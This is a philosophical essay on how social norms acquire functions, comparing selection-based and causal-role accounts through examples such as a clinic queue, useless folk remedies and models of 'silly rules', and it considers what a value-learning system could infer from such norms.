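Elster's main complaint was that people who offer functional explanations usually assume the feedback loop instead of demonstrating it. In the town that closes its shops on Sundays, it is easy to show that people benefit from a shared day off. To show that this benefit explains why the shops stay closed, someone would need evidence such as shop workers having voted down proposals to open on Sundays because they wanted to keep their day off.

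Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa accept this complaint but call it "an enormous mistake" to require that the effect be unintended and unrecognised. Someone notices almost every recurring effect. The requirement also makes explanations harder to refute, because if the effect must go unrecognised, the fact that nobody mentions it doesn't count against the explanation. Cooks know why they call "behind", and it would be strange if that knowledge stopped the call from having a function.

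The benefit to the group also seems unnecessary. If a rule silences its critics and this keeps the rule in place, that effect explains why the rule persists, whether or not the group benefits. The remaining conditions are an effect and a feedback loop, which are close to Wright's two conditions with the added requirement that someone find the mechanism.

### Do institutions exist because they help people cooperate?

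In *The functions of institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2019) apply the account to institutions in general. They argue that the function of institutions is to produce cooperative benefits, meaning gains that people can get only by coordinating their actions.

They start from the premise that an institution is a set of rules in equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by being the only one to break them. Their example is two drivers, Ann and Bob, who keep meeting at a crossroads. Ann could always go first, or Bob could, but either arrangement is unfair. If each tosses a coin, half the time they will both go or both wait. A traffic light makes a new rule possible, "stop on red, go on green", which is fair and efficient. Neither driver has reason to break it while the other keeps it.

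The next premise is that such rules bring benefits people could not get without them. Money is an example. If Ann produces meat and wants vegetables, and Bob grows vegetables but doesn't want meat, they cannot barter. With money, Ann can sell her meat to someone else and buy vegetables from Bob.

They then argue that these benefits help explain why institutions last. An arrangement that benefits its participants gives them a reason to stick to it, so it tends to reinforce itself. Producing cooperative benefits therefore meets Wright's conditions for being the function of institutions, and each type of institution has its own version of this function. One function of money, for example, is to solve the problem Ann and Bob had with barter. A companion piece, *Institutions and Functions* (Guala and Hindriks 2020), uses functions to tell one type of institution from another.

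The benefits need not be shared equally. Hindriks and Guala allow that gender norms may produce cooperative benefits for couples while subordinating women. They treat the values that an institution serves, or should serve, as a separate matter.

The weak step is from equilibrium to benefit. An equilibrium lasts because each person would lose by breaking the rule alone, but that doesn't mean anyone gains from having the rule. Suppose every family in a town pays for a ruinously expensive wedding because any family that didn't would lose face. They might all be better off if they stopped together, yet the custom could be as stable as the traffic light. In reply to a related worry, Hindriks and Guala say that many explanations of bad solutions are consistent with their approach. If so, the fact that an institution has lasted is poor evidence that it helps anyone.

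*Against Guala and Hindriks' Functionalist Theory of Institutions* (Larue 2025) raises three objections. The first is that knowing the benefits of cooperation doesn't let us predict which institution will emerge. Drivers could avoid collisions by keeping left, by keeping right, or by keeping right on weekdays and left at weekends. So the theory can't explain why Swedes drive on the right and the British on the left.

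This is true but weakens the account only slightly. Hindriks and Guala admit that the emergence of institutions is "often a haphazard process" and that they explain only how functions relate to institutions' continued existence. Larue reads them as trying to explain emergence as well, and some of their wording suggests this. But a selected-effects account doesn't need to explain where a variant came from, so it can leave the British choice of driving on the left to a historical explanation.

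Larue's second objection is more serious. If every institution solves a coordination problem by definition, then every institution has cooperative benefits, including those that died out and those nobody ever tried. These benefits therefore can't explain why some institutions survive and others don't. Larue considers the reply that the theory explains only why people have property laws of some kind, for example, and rejects it as uninteresting.

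Hindriks and Guala could give the better reply that benefits come in degrees. They already describe the coin toss as inefficient and the traffic light as efficient, so they could claim that institutions with larger benefits tend to outlast those with smaller ones. This would be a proper selection hypothesis, but it could easily be false. Larue cites the economist Douglass North's work on property regimes in Latin America, which persisted although North judged them deeply inefficient.

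The third objection is that Hindriks and Guala offer no historical evidence. Larue grants that incentives could supply Elster's feedback loop, since every driver who keeps to one side gives the next driver a reason to do the same. But showing that an institution could have arisen or lasted in this way does not show that it did. Larue's own example is Sweden, where people drove on the left until one Sunday morning in September 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right. Most voters had rejected the change in a referendum twelve years earlier. An account in which Swedish travellers happened to pass each other on the right and slowly settled into the habit would therefore be false, however plausible it seemed.

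### Leftover rules, amulets and a rule enacted yesterday

The office rule about printing three copies of every report once supplied three departments that have since merged. If selection at any time in the past can give a norm its function, the rule still has that function. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that only selection in the recent past should count. On his view, the rule has lost its function and is vestigial, like the human appendix in Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa's comparison.

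No fixed number of years can settle what counts as recent. An office that reviews its rules every month could keep or drop a useless one within a year, while a rule about royal succession might be reconsidered once in a generation. Selection also needs alternatives. If everyone has kept a useful rule for a century and nobody has tried doing without it, there has been no recent selection, so restricting function to recent selection seems to deny the rule a function even though it works perfectly. A defender could reply that people do sometimes lapse, as when a new cook forgets to call and gets burned, and that these lapses test the rule, but that reply doesn't help with a rule that nobody ever breaks.

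A leftover rule can also acquire a new function. The manager might keep requiring three copies because the rule reveals which employees are obedient. An observer would see the same printing and scolding as before.

An amulet against ghosts raises a different problem, because it has never done what people wear it to do. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa use the term "phantom function" for a job that a thing is meant to do but cannot. Warding off ghosts can't be the amulet's selected effect, since an effect that never occurs can't explain anything. People's belief in the effect is separate from the effect itself, and can explain a good deal, including why they buy amulets.

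Ruling out one function for the amulet doesn't establish that it has another, such as comforting the wearer. The sociologist Robert Merton assumed that Hopi rain ceremonies do not produce rain, and explained their persistence by a hidden function, which was to strengthen ties within the group. The ceremonies may well do this, but a hidden function needs a feedback loop as much as any other function does. If amulets do comfort people, someone still has to show that the comfort kept amulets in use, for example because people who felt no comfort stopped wearing them.

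A new rule has the opposite problem, because it may work perfectly but has no past. Suppose a council voted yesterday to ban parking outside a school so that drivers can see children crossing. On a strict reading of the account, the ban has no function yet, because no earlier instance of it has had any effect.

Millikan's definition has a second clause for such cases. Something new can inherit the function of bringing about *F* from its producer, if the producer has that function and normally performs it by making things of this kind. If the council has the function of keeping streets safe and normally does so by passing rules, the ban has that function from the start. Garson would treat a honeycomb or a car engine as an artefact, whose function comes from design and use and needs a separate theory. One could treat a written rule the same way. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa hold that design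 produces a variant that can do a job immediately, but that only later selection gives it a proper function, their term for a selected effect.

These answers differ mainly in how they use the word "function". Under any of them, yesterday's minutes are good evidence of what the council intended, but they don't reliably show why the ban will still exist in twenty years. By then the children may use another entrance, and the ban may survive because residents like a quiet street.

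### How useless remedies can spread

Selection can favour practices that don't help the people who adopt them, as with amulets and stubborn rules. This may be true even in medicine, although sick people want to get well and tend to give up on remedies that fail. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how remedies spread, in which useless ones can do better than effective ones.

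In the model, a sick person uses a remedy and other sick people copy it. They copy what they see, without judging whether it works, because it is hard to know whether someone else had the same illness or would have recovered anyway. In the simplest version, the user stops displaying the remedy on recovering, giving up on it or dying. The remedy's success is the average number of people who copy it from one user:

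converts per user = 12 / (*R* + *A* + 0.024)

The 12 means that a user who stayed ill for a year would win over 12 people. *R* is the rate of recovery per year, *A* is the rate at which users abandon the remedy, and 0.024 is the death rate. Users give up sooner when recovery is slow, so *A* = 40.17 × *e*^(−*R*/2).

Without treatment, the illness lasts two months on average, so the recovery rate *R* is 6 per year. A useless remedy leaves *R* unchanged. Its users abandon it at a rate of 2 per year, and each wins about 1.50 converts. Almost nobody abandons a remedy that doubles *R* to 12, but each user wins only 0.99 converts. Because users of the effective remedy recover sooner, they display it for only 30 days on average, compared with about 45 for the useless one. A remedy needs more than one convert per user to keep spreading, so in this example the useless remedy can spread and the effective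 one eventually dies out.

These figures depend partly on the maximum abandonment rate, which Tanaka and colleagues set so that a completely useless remedy would spread best. If users abandon remedies twice as readily, the remedy that spreads best is mildly effective and shortens the illness to about 1.6 months. If they abandon remedies half as readily, the remedy that spreads best is harmful and lengthens the illness to about 2.6 months. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that social norms in favour of traditional remedies could make people persist with them. A village that mocked anyone who gave up its traditional cure might therefore help a harmful cure to spread.

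A remedy can work only so badly and still spread. One that prevented recovery altogether would win only 0.30 converts per user, since nearly everyone would abandon it within weeks.

The result reverses when people go on displaying a remedy after they recover. Suppose a healthy user wins converts at a tenth of the rate of a sick one. The useless remedy then gets about 1.9 converts per user and the effective one about 11.3, because people who recover keep displaying it for years. Recurring illnesses also tend to favour effective remedies, since people who recover quickly and fall ill again can display the remedy repeatedly. Under the model, useless remedies should therefore be most common where people use a remedy only while ill and rarely need it twice.

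How far this explains real medicine depends on whether people copy treatments without regard to results. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that if people strongly preferred remedies that worked, only effective ones would spread. They cite research on baby names, pottery designs and dog breeds as evidence of blind copying. But baby names aren't meant to cure anything, so parents may copy them more blindly than patients copy treatments. A closer example is "firing", in which people burn the legs of lame horses as a treatment. Owners have done this for millennia and many still do, although trials have shown that it doesn't work. The persistence of firing fits the model, but it would also fit other models.

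Hong (2023), in *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies*, shows that useless remedies can persist even when people copy the remedies they hear have worked. In the paper's model, patients try one remedy, switch to another if they haven't recovered after a certain time, and credit whichever they tried last. Suppose a good remedy takes 5 days to work on average and a poor one takes 10, with a standard deviation of 2 days for each. If people wait 8 days before switching, about 93% of the population ends up crediting the good remedy. If they wait only 4 days, the figure falls to 59%, because many people who try the good remedy first give up just before it works. In Hong's fieldwork among the Nuosu of southwest China, people often stressed the success of traditional healing and mentioned only when pressed that they had been to hospital first.

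Selection can make a practice common without benefiting the people who adopt it. In the simplest version of Tanaka and colleagues' model, a harmful remedy keeps its users ill for longer, so others have more time to see them using it. Prolonging illness helps to explain why the remedy spreads, so the selected-effects account, taken literally, implies that this is its function. A useless remedy doesn't affect the illness, so no effect of its own on health explains why it is common. It spreads more than an effective remedy only because the effective one cures its users, who then stop displaying it.

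Many people will find it absurd that a medicine could have the function of keeping patients ill. Requiring a function to benefit whoever follows the practice would avoid this. But then a rule that persists because it silences critics could not have silencing them as its function, unless the silence benefited the people who follow the rule.

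## Function as the part a norm plays in a working system

A new cook who asks what calling "behind" does for tonight's service is asking about the call's present effect, not its history. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) gives the standard account of function for questions of this kind.

One of its examples is an assembly line. The work consists of separate tasks, and a worker's function is whichever task helps to explain how the line as a whole can make its product. The worker may also hum and warm the room, but humming doesn't help to explain how the line makes cars, so it isn't a function on the line. In general, the function of *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis of how *s* is able to do *G*, if and only if

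- *x* is able to do *F* in *s*, and
- the analysis correctly explains how *s* is able to do *G*, partly by pointing out that *x* can do *F*.

Philosophers call a function in this sense a causal role. A thing can have a causal role whatever its history and whether or not it benefits anyone, but it must actually be able to perform that role. An amulet therefore can't have the causal role of warding off ghosts, even if its maker intended it to.

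A thing's causal role doesn't explain why it exists. A knife doesn't exist because someone uses it to tighten a screw, and Cummins thinks much the same is true of organs. Many single-celled animals have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out excess water. Some sea-dwelling species have one too, although they have no excess water. In his view, an animal grows the sac because its genes specify it, whether or not the sac is useful, and natural selection only weeds out animals whose genes specify something harmful.

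*Functional Analysis and Etiology* defends the opposite view, that what an organ does can help explain why it is there. This must be true of norms at least some of the time. Cummins allows that a designer may see a device work in one system and therefore put a similar one into another. People often adopt rules this way, as when a cook who has worked in a kitchen with few burns brings its habit of calling "behind" to a new kitchen.

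### A queue in a clinic

Suppose a walk-in clinic has one doctor and a full waiting room. The system is the waiting room with its staff, patients and equipment. The capacity to explain is the system's ability to get every patient in to see the doctor one at a time, with urgent cases first and the rest in order of arrival. Four parts of the system account for most of this capacity.

| Part | Contribution | What happens without it |
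|---|---|---|
| Ticket machine | Records who came first | Patients argue about the order |
| Nurse | Spots people who can't safely wait and moves them up | A very sick child waits behind ten sore throats |
| Receptionist | Calls the next patient when the doctor is free | The doctor sits idle, or two patients go in at once |
| Norm against pushing in | Keeps patients in their seats until someone calls them | The boldest go first, and the nurse's sorting is wasted |

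Relative to this capacity, the norm's function is to keep patients in their seats until their turn. It depends on the other parts to do this, since without tickets or a list nobody would know whose turn it was. The norm also makes people bored, but their boredom doesn't help explain the capacity.

Cummins doesn't think every such analysis is worth giving. It is more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the ability of the whole and different from it in kind, and when much depends on how the parts are organised. Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, illustrate this with the crushing jaw of an imaginary fish. If one strong muscle forces two bones together, there is little to analyse. If instead the jaw grinds in a complicated rolling motion, and a weak muscle swings one bone into place at the right moment, the muscle's action is far simpler than the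 jaw's and quite unlike it. The clinic example meets these tests reasonably well, since staying in a chair is simple and nothing like sorting sick people by urgency.

### Can any effect be a function?

The same waiting room also spreads influenza. An epidemiologist could explain how by pointing to the closed windows, the shared door handle and the norm that keeps healthy people sitting beside sick ones until their number is called. The norm's function, relative to the clinic's capacity to spread influenza, is to hold people together in one room.

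The main complaint about causal-role theories is that almost any effect becomes a function once someone picks a suitable system and capacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of dirt that lodges in a pipe and lets water flow only one way. The dirt contributes to the pipe's control of the flow, so it seems to have the function of a valve. Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, gives the example of the heart, whose function would be to make thumping noises if the investigator wanted to understand the sound of the circulation.

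Cummins accepts as true every step of an analysis that explains the noise of the whole system by the heart's throb, but thinks the analysis isn't worth giving, because the throb is hardly simpler than that noise or different from it in kind. The less the organisation of the parts matters, the less sense it makes to speak of functions. There is no sharp cutoff, which Cummins concedes may be "philosophically disappointing".

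Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, tries to be more exact about which systems give their parts functions. These are mechanisms, whose parts act on one another in a particular arrangement and order. Craver contrasts them with a glass of gin, whose volume is the sum of smaller volumes and stays the same however one stirs it or swaps one portion for another. The noise level in the clinic is a little like this, since each conversation adds to it more or less separately. But the order in which patients see the doctor depends on the nurse looking at people before the receptionist calls them, and the two couldn't do each other's jobs just by swapping places.

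Critics object that, on this account, clouds would have the function of making rain. Amundson and Lauder reply that scientists don't in practice carry out the whimsical analyses that philosophers invent. A functional analysis of rainfall would be of no interest, because the parts have no complex functional organisation. Following Ruth Millikan, they add that everything in the actual world with interesting causal roles has a history of natural selection, or was made by creatures that do. This reply is less convincing for social life. In a bank run, each withdrawal frightens other depositors into withdrawing too, and this sequence explains how the bank collapses. Although the depositors have a history of natural selection, bank runs were neither selected nor designed.

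These replies deal with the dirt and the noise but not with the influenza. The clinic is a mechanism for spreading influenza, with simple parts and a complicated organisation. Craver accepts cases like this, noting that heart disease has mechanisms and that a containing system may be destructive. This seems right for science, since an epidemiologist needs to know what each part of the room contributes to an outbreak.

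### Choosing the system is a value judgement

Knowing what part a norm plays in a system is not enough for a value learner, which has to work out which of the norm's contributions people would want to keep. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1995 that all talk of functions depends on values. On his view, we say that the heart's function is to pump blood because we value survival, and if we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump.

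Weber replies in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* that a claim about function is incomplete until someone names a goal. If the goal is circulating oxygen, "the heart's function is to pump blood" becomes "the circulation of oxygen depends on the heart's pumping". That is true whatever anyone values, and values affect only whether it is worth knowing.

Weber's reply also applies to the clinic. The norm helps patients see the doctor in order, and it also helps influenza spread. Both are facts, but a learner deciding what to preserve needs to know which of them counts in the norm's favour, and it can't learn that from any amount of causal analysis.

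The choice of what to explain is often less obvious than the one between treating people and infecting them. Suppose three patients arrive almost together and need 30, 5 and 10 minutes with the doctor. If they go in order of arrival, they wait 0, 30 and 35 minutes, an average of about 22. If the shortest appointments go first, the average wait is about 7 minutes. A learner explaining how the clinic keeps average waits short would correctly classify the order-of-arrival rule as an obstacle, while a learner explaining how the clinic gives everyone a fair and predictable turn would correctly classify it as an essential part.

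The analysis also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The queue may work perfectly inside the clinic while people who can't take a morning off never come, and only an analysis of how the whole town looks after its sick would include them. A learner can't assume that the world already marks out the right system. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, argue against Craver that if functions depend on a perspective, so do the levels of the system that contains them.

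The learner studies norms to find out what people value, but it needs to know what they value to decide which of a norm's effects matter. This is less circular than it looks, because people's broad wants are easier to learn than the worth of a particular norm. A learner that already knows that patients want treatment and don't want influenza can work out that they have reason to keep the queue and open a window. It does have to learn those broad wants from evidence other than the queue.

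### Functional equivalents and hidden functions

Even if a norm contributes to something people want, they may not need that particular norm. Robert Merton criticised fellow sociologists for treating existing institutions as indispensable when other arrangements could do the same job. Such an alternative is called a functional equivalent. The clinic could take appointments, for example. Cummins similarly observes that if an animal's blood circulates, one can infer that something circulates it, but not that a heart does, because surgeons can install an artificial pump.

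A learner can replace a norm with a functional equivalent and keep the function. But two norms are equivalent only relative to a particular capacity of the system. Appointments may keep order as well as tickets do, yet they don't help someone who falls ill that morning. Some pensioners may also come to the waiting room partly for the company, which they would lose with appointments.

An equivalent that is already in place can also hide what a norm does. A person with two healthy kidneys can manage without the left one, as Cummins notes, but the left kidney still has the function of cleaning blood. Similarly, if the ticket machine breaks and patients keep order by remembering who was there before them, that doesn't show the tickets had been doing nothing.

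Merton also distinguished manifest functions, which the participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. The distinction helped sociologists make sense of customs that looked irrational. Hopi rain ceremonies, for example, were supposed to have the latent function of strengthening group ties. But many effects are neither manifest nor latent. The pensioners know that they meet friends in the waiting room, and some go there for that reason, though whoever set up the queue had no such aim.

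Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, citing a 1982 critique by Colin Campbell, point out that Merton used "latent" variously to mean unintended, unrecognised, unanticipated, unofficial or merely undisclosed. One of his best-known examples is the political machine, an illegal organisation that unofficially provided important services to its community, though the people involved knew quite well what they were doing.

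The differences matter to a learner that can ask questions, because people may describe an unofficial effect willingly and lie about a secret one, but they can't report an effect that nobody has noticed.

### Do societies maintain themselves?

Some theorists always take the relevant capacity to be the system's own survival, so they don't have to choose one case by case. On this account, pumping blood is a function of the heart because it keeps the body alive, and the living body in turn maintains the heart. A function is then something a part does now, as on Cummins's account, but it also helps explain why the part is still there.

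Talcott Parsons, a leading American sociologist of the mid-twentieth century, applied this idea to whole societies. He thought societies correct disturbances to social order much as a warm-blooded animal corrects its temperature. Critics saw this as a defence of existing institutions, but radicals used the same idea. Some Marxists described the state as the part of capitalist society that repairs it after each crisis.

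Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa doubt that societies are systems of this kind. An animal has a clear boundary and tends to die when someone tampers with its organs, whereas a society has no such boundary and continues to exist when people change its institutions. If the clinic abolished its queue, patients would argue more, but the town would carry on. Merton objected that sociologists should find out how tightly the parts of a society fit together rather than assume it. The answer will vary, since a military unit can have a shared purpose in a way that a crowd can't.

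Even when a group maintains itself, its survival is a doubtful measure of what its members value. A criminal gang may last for decades because of norms that most of its members would be glad to escape. The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends a related account based on contributions to goals. It can explain malfunction without appealing to selection, because a part that fails to serve the goal at an adequate rate is working badly. This account is attractive for organisms, but the members of a society have conflicting goals, so a learner would again have to choose which ones to count.

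### Four norms under both accounts

The accounts based on selection and on causal role usually agree about a useful norm that people have kept because it is useful. They disagree, or agree in an unhelpful way, about norms like these:

| Norm | Function by past selection | Function by present causal role |
|---|---|---|
| Shops close on Sundays, once for religious reasons; a football league now relies on the free day | Religious observance | Freeing players on the same day, relative to the league's ability to hold matches |
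| Staff print three copies of each report for departments that have since merged | Supplying the departments, or none if only recent selection counts | None, relative to keeping staff informed |
| A council voted yesterday to ban parking outside a school | None yet, on a strict reading | Keeping the view clear if drivers obey, relative to children crossing safely |
| A firm that underpays women forbids staff to discuss wages | Hiding the difference in pay, if managers kept the ban for that reason | Hiding the difference in pay, relative to the firm's ability to underpay women |

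In the town with the football league, a learner that relied only on selection might notice that hardly anyone goes to church, conclude that Sunday closing had lost its purpose, and recommend opening the shops. The league would then lose the players who work in those shops. A learner that relied on causal role would recommend keeping the shops closed, if it had examined the league.

If the players began to campaign for Sunday closing and won, the new use would become a selected effect as well, and it could be hard to date the change. Amundson and Lauder use insect wings to illustrate this difficulty. In experiments with models, Kingsolver and Koehl found that very short wings gave no advantage in flight but helped an insect warm up. Selection may therefore have favoured wings first for warmth and only later for flight. Nobody can identify the wing size at which this changed, and some insects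 still use large wings to warm themselves.

A learner that counted selection at any time in the past would keep printing the three copies. A learner that looked for causal roles would stop if it was trying to explain how the office keeps its staff informed. But Cummins argues that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly even if flying no longer helped them survive. In the same way, if a clerk still puts the copies into three trays, the rule still contributes to filling the trays. A learner that analysed the filing system without asking whether anyone read the files would therefore keep printing the copies too.

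A strict selection-based learner would give yesterday's parking ban less weight than the rule about three copies, only because the ban is new. On the causal-role account, the ban can have a function from the first morning, but only if it works. If drivers park at the corner instead and block the view there, the ban doesn't help children cross safely, whatever the council intended. A learner that judged the ban by its present role would also have only one day of traffic as evidence.

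Both accounts give the wage ban the same function, and neither provides a reason to object to it. A learner that preserved every selected effect would help enforce the ban, and so would one that set out to protect the firm's control over its wage bill. In an analysis of how staff bargain for fair pay, the same ban would be an obstacle. Sociologists who explain an injustice by what it does for someone are not defending it. Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, whom Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote, argues that racial structures exist because they benefit members of the dominant race. Neither definition settles the moral question of whether such a function counts in a norm's favour.

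### Does history matter to the decision?

Someone deciding whether to drop a norm needs to know what would happen without it. That depends on what the norm does now and would do in future, not on how it arose. Suppose two towns have the same Sunday closing with the same effects, but one adopted it for religious reasons and the other because shop workers fought for a day off. Ending it would have the same consequences in both. On this argument, the decision depends on the norm's present causal role, and its history is only evidence about that role. If villagers kept a rule about clearing ditches because it prevented floods, it probably still prevents them, unless the river has moved. Such evidence is most useful when an effect is rare, because observing a few dry years tells people little about whether a rule prevents floods.

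It is often harder to establish why a trait was selected than what it does now. Amundson and Lauder point out that an anatomist can measure what a muscle does but can rarely show what past selection favoured it for. Even when biologists know which effect selection favoured, they may not know which trait produced it. If the insects that fly longest leave the most offspring, wing area, muscle chemistry and body length may all change together. Similarly, when people copy everything a successful farmer does, it may be hard to tell which of the copied customs contributed to the farmer's success.

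Evidence about what a norm does now also bears on its history. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa explain that evidence that a rule doesn't work is a strong reason to reject the idea that people keep it because it works, but evidence that it does work leaves open why it exists. For example, an organisation that adopts a formal policy and never applies it can't be keeping the policy for its efficiency. This inference is safe only if conditions have stayed the same. Otherwise, it would lead a learner to deny that the three copies ever had a use.

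The case for giving history a larger part begins with the difference between an adaptation and a fortuitous benefit, which the evolutionary biologist George Williams insisted on in 1966. A description of present effects can't distinguish the two. Suppose the cooks in two kitchens shout "behind", and the shouting has the same causal role in both, preventing burns. In the first kitchen the habit survives because it prevents burns, but in the second it survives only because the head chef likes it. If both head chefs retire, the shouting may stop in the second kitchen and burns may become common there. If a new layout makes the calls useless, the first kitchen will probably drop them, while the second will probably keep them.

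History also helps in deciding whether to repair or discard a norm. Suppose patients at the clinic start jumping the queue and nobody stops them. The norm can no longer keep order, so on the causal-role account it no longer has that function, just as a heart that can't pump no longer has the function of pumping. Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists can recognise a diseased heart by its tissue, without mentioning functions. A learner could likewise recognise the neglected norm from a notice on the wall, but the notice wouldn't show what the norm was supposed to achieve. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that even explanations of how bodies work use a notion of normal function that Cummins's original definition doesn't capture.

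These are good reasons to study history, but mostly as evidence. The head chef's taste affects whether the habit will last, and the clinic's past suggests what a repaired norm could do. A learner that could predict how each kitchen would respond to every change wouldn't need the kitchens' histories to decide what to do about the shouting. No learner can predict that much, so one that ignored history would make avoidable mistakes. History also doesn't settle which effects are worth having. For example, the effect that kept the wage ban in place is the one that underpaid staff would most like to end.

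The argument from consequences fails for practices that people value for their history. A town might keep two minutes' silence every November because the families of its war dead began it. A newly invented silence might be just as calming and bring as many people together, but the town wouldn't accept it as a replacement. A learner that looked only at causal roles would not understand this refusal, because the townspeople are attached to the silence's history, even if one could call that attachment a present effect.

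## Arbitrary rules that help a group hold together

A learner that examined norms one at a time could also miss an effect that many norms produce only in combination. Suppose a tennis club requires white clothing, bans phones on the terrace and expects opponents to shake hands. Breaking one of these rules causes no material harm. But a new member who sees people object to a coloured shirt learns that members speak up when someone breaks a rule. They would probably also speak up if someone took a wallet from the changing room.

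Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2018. The rule about white clothing is "silly" in their sense, whereas important rules, such as speed limits, directly benefit other people. A team that included two of the same researchers published a second model as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022.

The argument that a group is better off with such rules rests mainly on the two models, because the later studies that use silly rules do not test it. *Normative Modules* (2024) gives simulated agents a way to learn whose rules a community enforces, so that they can learn to ignore a would-be authority that everyone else ignores. Wynn et al. (2026) and Li et al. (2026) used silly rules to test language models.

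### A game about who will punish

In the 2018 model, members of a group meet in pairs, and a rule drawn at random governs each meeting. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish a violation when they are the bystander, and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small payoff *c* in each meeting to signal that they are punishers. An outsider, called a scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.

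The victim gains 1 point if the scofflaw obeys an important rule and loses 1 if the scofflaw breaks it, while silly rules don't affect the victim's score. Leaving aside the points lost to signalling, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

Nobody knows the true share of punishers. Each member estimates it as

α / (α + β),

adding 1 to α after meeting a punisher and 1 to β after meeting a non-punisher. The starting values express how confident the member is. Someone who starts with α = 30 and β = 20 estimates the share at 60%, and meeting one non-punisher lowers this only to 59%. Someone who starts with 1.2 and 0.8 also estimates 60%, but one non-punisher lowers it to 40%. Members can leave at any time for a payoff of zero. Once they leave they learn nothing more about the group, so they never have a reason to return.

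A meeting under a silly rule carries no risk for the victim and is as informative about the bystander as one under an important rule. The density *d* is the share of meetings that fall under silly rules. These meetings are added to the important ones, so at a density of 0.9 a member has ten meetings in the time that would otherwise contain one.

The model also assumes that members value later rewards less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each meeting they have to wait. Extra meetings would then make important rewards seem further away, although they arrive no later. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adjust the factor to

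γ_*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ).

If γ = 0.9 and half of the meetings are silly, the adjusted factor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The discount weights on important meetings then add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10, the same total as without silly rules, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Any advantage of silly rules in the model must therefore come from the information they provide.

### Why free silly rules remove the uncertainty

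The value of perfect information is how much more a member could expect to earn by knowing the true share of punishers from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, this value falls to zero as *d* approaches 1.

The proof considers a member who stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings and then decides once and for all whether to leave. An average of √(1 − *d*) of those meetings are important. At a density of *d* = 0.99, the member watches 10 bystanders and faces an average of 0.1 important meetings. At 0.9999, those numbers are 100 and 0.01. As the density rises, the member learns more at less risk, and in the limit decides as well as someone who knew the share all along. The best possible strategy must do at least as well as this one.

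Taken literally, the proof implies that a group can never have too many silly rules. The simulations show what happens when signalling has a downside.

### Cheap rules and expensive ones

In the first set of simulations, 60% of each group's 100 members were punishers, and members were already confident of this (α = 30, β = 20). They had nothing to learn from silly rules, so the rules were only a burden. At a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with a high density of silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the lowest density kept their size.

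A rough calculation explains the collapse. A victim under an important rule gains 0.2 points on average when 60% of bystanders are punishers. Members are victims half the time, so each important meeting is worth about 0.1 points to them. At a density of 0.95, there are 20 meetings for each important one, and a punisher loses 0.02 points in every meeting, or 0.40 in all. Punishers therefore do better by leaving, and the others then have no protection. Punishers break even at five meetings for each important one, a density of 0.8.

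Silly rules helped when members were unsure of each other and signalling took little effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the share of punishers at 60% but reset the starting values to 1.2 and 0.8, as if a scandal had shaken everyone's confidence. Each timestep was long enough for one important meeting on average. About 75% of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survived for 250 timesteps, and they still had about 50 members each. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members, because people left after a few unlucky meetings and never found out that they had been wrong about the group.

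In the last set, the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, so members were better off leaving. Most of the dense groups broke up after a few timesteps, and the sparse ones took longer. In this model, silly rules therefore help members find out sooner whether a group is worth staying in, which can break it up as well as hold it together.

All of this holds only if a person who punishes one kind of violation punishes every kind. The members who object to coloured shirts at the tennis club might ignore a theft by a friend. If so, their objections are weaker evidence that they would punish theft than the model implies, and may even mislead a newcomer.

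The model also leaves out the burden of obeying, since only outsiders have to obey. This makes the Awá arrows, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to introduce silly rules, an awkward illustration, because the needless steps in making them may take a lot of work.

### Practice at punishing

The second model concerns how a group learns to enforce rules. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) placed eight learning agents at a time in a simple two-dimensional world with plenty of berries. The agents began by acting at random and learned from the points they received.

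Berries of one colour are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and can't easily tell which one harmed it. People who eat maize face a similar problem. Eating maize that hasn't been soaked in an alkaline solution damages health over the long term, and many cultures that depend on maize soak it without knowing why.

An agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see the change itself. Any agent can fire a punishing beam at another, with these results:

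| Action | Points for the agent | Points for its target |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 | – |
| Eating a berry once poisoned | +1 | – |
| Punishing an agent that has broken no taboo | −20 | −35 |
| Punishing an agent that has broken a taboo | +15 | −35 |

Even a correct punishment leaves the group with 20 fewer points overall. Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with both that taboo and the silly rule, a second taboo on a harmless berry.

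The agents learned to avoid the poison only when their group had a taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. After the initial learning, groups with a taboo also earned more in total, despite the reward lost through punishing.

Agents first stopped punishing at random. They then got better at catching those who had broken a taboo, and as punishment became more reliable, they learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Groups with two taboos broke them more often at first, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Later, these groups ate fewer forbidden berries than the groups with one taboo, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

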